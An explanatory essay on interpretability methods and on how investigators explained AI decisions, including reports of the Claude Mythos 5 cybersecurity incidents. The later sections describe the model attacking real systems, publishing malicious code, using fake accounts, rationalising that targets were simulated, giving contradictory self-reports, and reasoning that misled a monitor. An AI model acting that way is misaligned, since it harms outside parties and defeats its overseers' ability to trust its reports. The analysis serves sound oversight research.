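To find out what the model does with the postcode, an investigator needs parts of the computation that a person can name. The obvious candidates are neurons, the units in a model's MLP layers, which, unlike attention, process each position in the text separately. But many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

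Their method therefore replaces neurons with features, units that ideally respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. The features come from a second network called a cross-layer transcoder, which researchers train to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the model's values at one layer and becomes active only if its input passes a threshold. It then contributes to the imitation of that layer and of every later one. If x(ℓ) stands for the model's values at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for the strengths of the features there, and ŷ(ℓ) for the imitated output of the MLP, then

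a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

E and D are weights that the transcoder learns, and JumpReLU sets any value below the threshold to zero. Training reduces the gap between the imitated and the real outputs, and penalises the transcoder for using many features at once so that explanations are short enough to read. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which only about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

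Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model whose parts people can inspect. Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same most probable next token as the original in 50% of cases. They excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

If a replacement model answers "eligible" where the original refused someone, an account of how it reached that answer is useless to that person. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They calculate the difference between the replacement and the original at every layer and position, and add it back in. They also copy the original's attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. These changes force the outputs to match exactly,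 so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

### The attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation for one prompt and one predicted token. (The CAGE method uses the same term for a diagram of how pieces of text influence each other.) Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the added differences, which Ameisen and colleagues call error nodes, and the candidates for the next token. An arrow from node s to node t has the strength

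(activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the values on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. For example, a "Texas" feature might receive 4.0 from features for Dallas, 1.0 from features for the word "state", −0.5 from various other features and 1.5 from error nodes, for a total of 6.0. The investigator can trace the first three contributions back towards the prompt, but not the 1.5 from error nodes, because these have no incoming arrows and no readable meaning.

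Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so software prunes the graph by removing the nodes and arrows that least influence the output. For one prompt asking for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how much of the graph remains at different pruning settings. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or removed nodes.

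| Nodes left after pruning | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then have to label the remaining features by hand. They read passages in which a feature is active, guess what the passages have in common, and group features that play the same role. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough. The simple diagrams in published papers therefore depend on several human choices and show less than the pruned graph.

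### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin.

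The graph contained both routes. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. This group and the Texas features together raised the logit for "Austin". The second route was a shortcut that skipped the Texas step.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They labeled and grouped the features first, then suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "name a capital" group largely unaffected, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" group instead, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

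They also swapped Texas for California. They identified the California features using a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the model must have used its internal representation of the state to choose the city. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin probably could not have produced that answer.

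An investigator could design a similar test for the postcode. If the graph links the postcode to the label through features for residence requirements, or through features for fraud or unreliability, suppressing those features should remove the postcode's effect on the label. Nobody has published such a test on a real benefits decision, and the postcode's influence may well pass through features that fit neither description.

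These checks are weaker than they look in some respects. Setting a feature to a negative value is a bigger change than switching it off, and Ameisen and colleagues usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement between graph and model can also be automatic, because the technique holds values fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on earlier features have to match the graph's predictions even if the graph is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and regard changes in the model's actual answer as the most important evidence, and the Sacramento result is strong by that standard.

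Precise predictions about how an intervention will change the output tend to fail. In another test, Haiku added 36 and 59, using one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. They also changed values in the local replacement model and the original model across many prompts and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

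### Where the graphs come up short

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that their published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate comes from one model and depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as satisfying, but it suggests that a court should not count on getting a trace for every output it asks about.

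Attention causes the most serious failures. A graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one position to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model correctly answered "B", and the graph traced this answer to features active at the correct option. But the graph left out the computation in the attention layers that identified 1945 as correct.

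The benefits model has much the same task, because it compares a form with a set of rules and then chooses between two labels. To apply the savings limit, it has to find the limit in the rules and the savings on the form. A graph might show that both numbers contributed to the refusal but omit the step that connected them.

Researchers have since made progress on this step. A model sets its attention to each earlier position by comparing a list of numbers at the current position, the query, with a list at that earlier position, the key. In *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues explained a failure of Claude 3.5 Haiku by finding which features in the keys and queries interacted. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user also stated a harmful intention. Features for harm in the keys interacted with a refusal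 feature in the query and lowered the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. They describe the work as preliminary, and they studied a family of very similar questions rather than one arbitrary request.

Error nodes can also prevent researchers from tracing what caused an output. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malicious software, using a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Such text was rare in the transcoder's training data. A badly scanned benefits form might cause the same problem.

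Sometimes an output depends partly on a feature that stayed inactive, and the graph shows only active features. Haiku, for example, has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for well-known people switch them off. If the model makes up an answer about a person, part of the reason is that the "can't answer" features were off. Researchers can look for relevant inactive features by comparing two prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin". For the benefits refusal, they could compare the applicant's form with a nearly identical form that the model accepted.

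Investigators can also mislabel features. Even in addition, where they could check a feature against every pair of two-digit numbers, Ameisen and colleagues found that they had misread some features when they relied on sample texts alone. For example, they thought one feature stood for any sum ending in 5, when it stood for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They expect dozens of slightly different kinds of refusal to be even harder to tell apart. A feature labeled "fraud" could stand for official letters or bank accounts.

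### One graph for each token

An attribution graph works backwards from the logits at one position, and the model computes new logits for every token. A complete account of a 500-token answer would therefore need 500 graphs, each with its own features to label and its own gaps.

If a benefits model writes only a label, one graph is enough, at the first token where "eligible" and "not eligible" differ. If the model samples, the graph can help explain why the odds were 55 to 45, but not why that particular label was drawn. The text before that token can still be much longer than the Dallas prompt, which has about ten tokens. At 235 active features per token, a 4,000-token prompt would have about 940,000 active features before pruning.

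If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before the label, the final graph may lead back only to the sentence "she is above the limit", and the investigator then needs to know why the model wrote that sentence. To choose which tokens to trace, the investigator can use resampling to find the sentence that changed the odds of a refusal, then trace its first few tokens. But an explanation that joins three graphs out of 500 does not cover the tokens in between, and a different selection could give a different impression. Whoever presents the explanation should say how they chose the tokens.

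### Turning activations into words

Newer tools avoid graphs and translate activations directly into language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the most ambitious of these, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation from one layer at one position and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and produces an estimate of the activation. If the estimate is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the activation's information.

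Training rewards the verbalizer for text that helps the reconstructor. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The two models first train on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary texts and reach a score of about 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

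This procedure rewards text that helps the reconstructor produce the right numbers, whether or not the text is true, and the verbalizer has learned to write short, confident summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts sometimes contained verifiably false claims about what the model had read. In these cases the general theme was usually right and the errors were in the details. If a passage mentioned a historical dynasty, for example, the text might name a king who did not appear in the passage. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

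Suppose the verbalizer describes the activation at the applicant's postcode as "applicant from a district with many false claims". The model may represent this, or the verbalizer may have invented it from the theme of benefits and addresses. An official can't tell which by reading the description. Even a correct description shows only that the activation contained the information, not that the model used it to choose the label.

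Both doubts need to be tested by experiment. Lindsey and colleagues had used attribution graphs to show that Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, already represented "rabbit" as the last word of the second line before it began that line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the task on Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, and the verbalizer's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they added it with enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

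The tool has also helped to explain a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This prompted the researchers to search the training data, where they confirmed the explanation by finding prompts translated into English with the replies left in the original language.

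The template lens is simpler. To build a template for the word "perhaps", researchers average the model's activations just before each "perhaps" in a large body of text. The lens then measures how closely a new activation resembles that average. It gives only a score for each word, so it can't produce a made-up story, but the score is hard to interpret. A high score for "refuse" on a benefits form could mean that the model was about to refuse the claim, or that it was processing a passage about refusals.

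Anthropic used both tools to investigate cyberattacks by Claude models on real systems. It treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence that a concept was present in the activations. But it has more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

A third tool, the Jacobian lens, uses average rates of change over many texts to estimate which words an intermediate activation makes the model more disposed to produce. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*) improved it by discarding groups of activations that gave noisy results and filtering out spurious words. The new version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* assesses the original lens. The reviewer expects it to be useful mainly for suggesting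 hypotheses and to produce many false positives. The reviewer wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, but adds that basically no existing method can be counted on to do so.

### Who can look inside

All these methods need the model's weights and its activations during a run, so a customer who rents a model can't use them. Circuit tracing also needs a transcoder, and the autoencoder needs its two companion models, each trained on the model under study. For a closed model such as Claude, only the provider can train them, unless it gives an outsider access.

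This affects regulators as well as applicants. A body that obtains a model's parameters under the EU AI Act would still have to train the companions itself or borrow the provider's. Training them is expensive, and the expense makes sense for a provider that will use the tools thousands of times but hardly for a dispute over one refusal. If the provider does the analysis, it also chooses which token to trace, how much to prune and which labels to use. An independent expert should at least be able to repeat the analysis with the same tools and make those choices differently.

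Outsiders have better options when a model's weights are public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished autoencoders for several popular open models, and Neuronpedia (2026) lets anyone try them on its website. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, trained transcoders with 589,824 features for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. So a benefits authority that runs an open model could hire an expert to examine a refusal without asking the developer.

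Researchers may also be able to work without companion models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether a model's own neurons could replace trained tools. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An investigator using neurons would still need the model's weights, but could start as soon as they had them.

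### Is a full account attainable?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have an understandable function, and that earlier researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence. Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because their function developed in steps. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of the cases had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had estimated that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, by its most generous measure.

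Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neurons are sparse, that people can describe them concisely, and that their activity is predictable. If this holds up, investigators could trace the original model rather than a replacement, without a transcoder or the error nodes that come with it.

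Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. More importantly, describing every neuron wouldn't explain an output, because an investigator would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combined when the model processed one form and why attention connected the parts it did.

Doubters can point to the results of making transcoders larger. Larger transcoders imitated the model more closely, and their features scored better on interpretability tests, but Ameisen and colleagues also found signs that the larger transcoders were slightly worse at predicting the effects of interventions. Features also became narrower. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. With narrower features, a person has to combine more of them to explain an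 output, which is close to Lillicrap and Kording's worry that a large network may have no short description.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Neither change proves that a full account is impossible. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, including the need to investigate incidents in which a model did something harmful.

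In such investigations, people want to know why a model took one particular action. As with the applicant's question about her postcode, answering this requires evidence about a few links in the computation, not a complete theory of the model. The Dallas experiment shows that researchers can sometimes get such evidence from a commercial model. They can't yet promise it for a particular refusal, and judging by the 2025 figures, they would fail more often than they succeeded.

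## Two investigations of what Claude Mythos 5 did

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated separate incidents to try to explain why Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic deployed in June, had attacked real systems during security tests. Both had far more access than a benefits applicant or a court is likely to get, so their reports are a good guide to how much anyone can currently find out about a single action by a model.

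Both incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The testers had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. In the incident covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Mythos 5 had no internet access according to the prompt, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published harmful software in a public repository, other organisations' systems installed it, and the model then gained access to one company's live database.

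In AISI's exercise, the testers deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the project of a developer unconnected to the exercise, and used fake accounts to press for approval. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model overstepped the bounds of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

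In both incidents, Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated. Better test environments would do much to fix the problem if it attacked because it mistakenly believed this. If it would have attacked anyway, its written reasoning was a poor account of its behaviour, and the problem is in the model. Both teams therefore had to find out whether the model's written reasoning was connected to its actions.

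### The claim Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic first described the incident on 30 July, along with two others involving different Claude models. It called them closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim about what Claude believed. The evidence had been the model's written reasoning, and the company now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims from Claude's own account alone.

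For the September report, Anthropic's researchers used four methods. They read the model's reasoning alongside its actions. They stopped the transcript at chosen points, inserted a question and collected the model's answers. They applied two of the activation tools described earlier, the natural language autoencoder and the template lens. Finally, they used resampling, which meant running the model many times from one point in the transcript, often after editing the text before that point, and counting how often it still took the same action.

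Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most because researchers are most familiar with them. It is less sure of resampling and the activation tools, whose results depend on details of the set-up and leave more room for interpretation. An edited transcript never perfectly reproduces the original environment, and a model that continues a transcript full of harmful actions may simply continue the pattern.

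The ranking is hard to accept as a guide to causes. Reading the reasoning had led to the mistaken claim in July, and experience with a kind of text doesn't make the text more accurate. In one of the company's own tests, the reasoning misled an AI monitor into concluding that nothing real was at stake. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, but about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning. A more useful guide appears elsewhere in the report. AI graders classified most of the outputs, and Anthropic is most confident in results that compare the same grader's verdicts under two conditions, as in the resampling experiments. A grader that is too strict or too lenient distorts both conditions similarly.

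### What the model wrote and answered

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, the researchers showed fresh copies of the model the tool outputs from the run, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified about 1% as signs of the real internet and treated 72% as part of the simulation. It hadn't addressed the question for the remaining 27%.

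Some of that gap is reasonable. The original model had been told it had no internet access, which is a reason to doubt an ordinary-looking website, and nobody had asked it to classify each output. But the gap is very large, and in at least one case the model noticed a sign of the real internet and explained it away in its next step.

Soon after the model committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its follow-up answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the software. It then rose because of compaction, a step in which the software running the model replaces earlier text with a summary when a task produces more text than the model can process at once. After the second compaction, the rate jumped to about 40%, although the facts hadn't changed.

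The wording of the question also affected the answers. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it retreated from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

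These contradictions are good evidence that the answers weren't stable reports of a belief. They don't show which answer was right, or whether the model had a settled view at all. The benefits authority official who asks a model why it refused someone faces the same difficulty, but will usually ask only once and so won't see a contradiction.

### Changing the evidence in the transcript

The resampling experiments tested the July explanation. The researchers went back to action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, and added evidence that the target was a real system, such as genuine certificate information. The evidence raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%. At an earlier point, action 58, that rate was higher, roughly 74% to 89%,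 and the evidence again made no significant difference to it.

So a model that had just written that its target might be real was about as likely to go ahead as one that hadn't. This is strong evidence against the view that a sincere mistake explains the attack, but it doesn't quite rule it out, because "might be real" leaves room for doubt. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation and would proceed regardless.

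A more explicit edit did change the model's behavior. When the researchers added a line stating that the connection led to a live host on the public internet, the model never published the software by the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. Mythos 5 apparently had to be nearly certain that the connection was real before it would stop, and Anthropic describes its willingness to continue without that certainty as reckless.

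The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They placed it near points where the model had taken harmful actions, and varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and the action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

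The instruction was the same each time, so its position made the difference. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it analysed in depth. Anyone who runs a similar test on a deployed model should therefore report where they made an edit as well as what they changed. A benefits authority may get a different label if it adds a corrected savings limit to the end of a prompt than if it corrects the limit in its original place.

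Similar attacks can have different causes. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model had already written that the company was real, and adding a record showing that the business was years old had almost no effect. It engaged with the company's systems in 69% of reruns before the edit and 67% after. When the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read from the systems and changed nothing. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's attack depended on whether it seemed to have permission, which an investigator who knew only about Mythos 5 might not have thought to test.

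### Internal values and training

The activation tools added little. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the template lens found raised signals for words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to something as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called the environment simulated. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of doubts that the model didn't write down. The autoencoder also described 4% of the model's reassuring follow-up answers as rationalisations, but those answers contained arguments that the environment was simulated, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

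Anthropic could also examine the model's training, which no outsider can do without its help. It found no single root cause. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 1.7% to 3.4% of the Mythos 5 training episodes it checked, but these didn't become more common as training went on, so training didn't obviously reward them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the environment was simulated. Those environments were in fact simulated, which may have encouraged the model to assume the same elsewhere.

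Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 probably contributed. Training for the first version included tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and the model earned a reward on them only for accepting failure. Training for the second left these tasks out. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company's tests at the time showed only a slight decline in alignment, so it became Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, its researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such tasks. In simulated tests, that copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, and Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

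This is good evidence that training affected the model's general tendency. It can't explain why the model chose to publish harmful software at one particular point in a run of nearly 1,900 actions, and Anthropic doesn't claim it does.

### How AISI edited the model's summary

AISI started with less certainty than Anthropic. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI's researchers didn't yet know when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it had believed it was in a fictional test. By October they had the model's full reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) that a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive information.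 Full reasoning was still harder to get than ordinary output. In one large evaluation, the team did 500 runs of Mythos 5 with summarised reasoning and only 100 with the full text, and used those 100 to analyse how it reasoned.

Their main experiment used compaction. They had the software summarise the original transcript up to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. To the model, these looked like things it had learned earlier in the task. With each edited summary, the researchers either let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator producing the tool results so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person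 and whether it was in scope.

This design gives the model the same facts while it is working and while it is answering a question, so any difference must come from the situation. With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs while working. "Continuing" included preparing, attempting or completing a harmful action. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

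An explicit prohibition worked much better than facts that implied one, which agrees with Anthropic's finding about direct statements. The two investigations differ on facts stated outright. One plain sentence was enough to stop the original plan in Anthropic's experiment, while AISI's 16 statements had no such effect. Their placement may explain the difference. Anthropic's sentence was in the output the model had just received, while AISI's statements were in a summary of earlier work, followed by up to 50 turns of activity. This is only a guess, because the investigations also used different tasks and different points in them.

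### What the gap between answers and actions means

The gap wasn't unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued it. But the size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

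The models' correct answers to direct questions don't show that they knew they were doing harm during the attacks, because a direct question makes a model consider something it might never have considered on its own. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may have reached the correct answer only because someone asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without knowing how Anthropic had trained it.

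They also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave when asked whether the developer was real. The most common, in 90% of the Mythos 5 answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the developer must be an AI agent planted by the testers, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. In 34% of its answers, the model argued that the exercise had to have a reliable solution and that the developer must therefore be part of it, which assumes the point in dispute.

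Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, and all of them supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the need to finish the task influences the conclusion. The comparison with weaker models is persuasive because it makes lack of ability an unlikely explanation. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer was real and readers are less likely to see an argument that the developer was real as faulty.

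The report lists several limitations. All the experiments concern cybersecurity exercises and took place in simulations, and the models sometimes noticed they were in one. Much of the analysis relies on what the models wrote, which the researchers see no clear way to verify. However, they say they couldn't have understood the incident at all without the written reasoning. Their evidence about causes in training is indirect.

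The original process produced summaries that described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim". The researchers replaced these words with neutral wording in all their experiments, even those with no added statements. They could therefore show that Mythos 5 attacks without the misleading words, but not how much those words contributed in July, when the model read its own mistaken description of the developer as established fact.

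Both investigations nevertheless found that the model's answers changed as it worked. When AISI's researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, it said more and more often that the developer was simulated, even when its summary included all 16 statements. Anthropic had seen admissions of harm decline in the same way in a different incident. The agreement is weaker evidence because the teams did not work entirely independently. They discussed their findings, both used versions of Anthropic's auditing software, and AISI had Claude Opus 5, one of the models under test, classify all the outputs.

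### Why newer models behave better

Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the AISI incident on 23 October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares them. Anthropic examined the most serious run in detail, along with the eight others in which the model overstepped the limits of the exercise. It rated the case about as serious as the Mythos 5 incident in its September report, although the model departed somewhat less from its task this time because it tried the permitted methods first. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models did such things far less often. They disagree about why: Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have helped, while AISI says the newer models may have been careful because they recognised a test.

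AISI's doubt comes from an evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended), and the newer Claude models wrote this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

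Anthropic's best evidence is the training experiment from September, because it compared two continuations of the same model. If extra alignment tasks lower the score for biased reasoning, similar tasks could well have improved later models. But the experiment also used simulated tests, and the extra training might have made the model better at recognizing them.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it thinks somebody is checking its conduct, but it may also behave worse because it thinks its targets are fake. When Anthropic simulated its own incident, it recorded severely harmful actions in 82% of Mythos 5 runs, 31% of Opus 5 runs and 33% of Mythos 5.1 runs. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's rates for the newer models are far higher than AISI's, at least partly because Anthropic's automated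 auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. Neither set of rates predicts how often these models would act this way in ordinary use.

Measuring how much the suspicion of a test changes behaviour could narrow the dispute. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hasn't reported this for its latest model, Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with interpretability tools judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of that model's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Until someone measures it, AISI's position is the safer one, because it disputes only that the results prove training helped, not that training helped.

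### The run that actually happened

Resampling shows what a model tends to do from a given point, but the original run is only one of the possible outcomes and may be an unusual one. In the third incident in Anthropic's report, for example, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then recognised the company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped. The transcript appears to show that the model stopped because it realised the company was real.

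When the researchers reran the model from that moment, however, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. When they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, it never stopped. Recognising a real company seems to have been necessary for the model to stop there, but it was usually not enough. When the researchers added a statement to the model's reasoning that the company was real, it stopped every time, but even a neutral insertion raised the rate to 14%. Anthropic says the original outcome may have been luck.

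The same limit applies to Mythos 5. In reruns from action 67, it went outside the exercise within the next few turns about 45% of the time. The researchers can say which edits would have changed those odds. But each rerun uses new random draws, so they can't say from these experiments what made the original run one of the 45%. The follow-up answers don't explain it either, because they come from an interruption that never happened in the original run. Anthropic adds that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and about what the evidence implied.

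Both organisations have given outsiders some means of interpreting the evidence for themselves. They have arranged for METR, an independent body that evaluates AI models, to examine their transcripts, and METR's agreement with Anthropic also lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it. Anthropic has published its Mythos 5 transcript, so readers can check Anthropic's quotations and dispute its interpretation, but repeating the experiments requires running the model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the safety classifiers on its released models would have blocked the exercise within the first 7,000 tokens.

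## Testing an explanation and wording the answer

Suppose the benefits authority has rerun the applicant's form on the serving model and drafted an explanation saying that the model labelled her "not eligible" because her savings exceed the limit. The authority should try to disprove this explanation before sending it.

### Changing the named cause

Suppose the limit is €10,000, her savings are €11,200, and the authority always takes the more probable label. If her savings were the reason, the label should change to "eligible" at €9,900 and stay "not eligible" at €15,000. It should also change if an official raises the limit in the retrieved rules to €12,000 without changing her savings. It should stay the same if the official changes her name or moves her postcode to another part of the authority's area. The official should write down these predictions before running the tests. The edits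 that should leave the label unchanged matter as much as the others, because a model so unstable that any edit reverses its label would also switch to "eligible" at €9,900.

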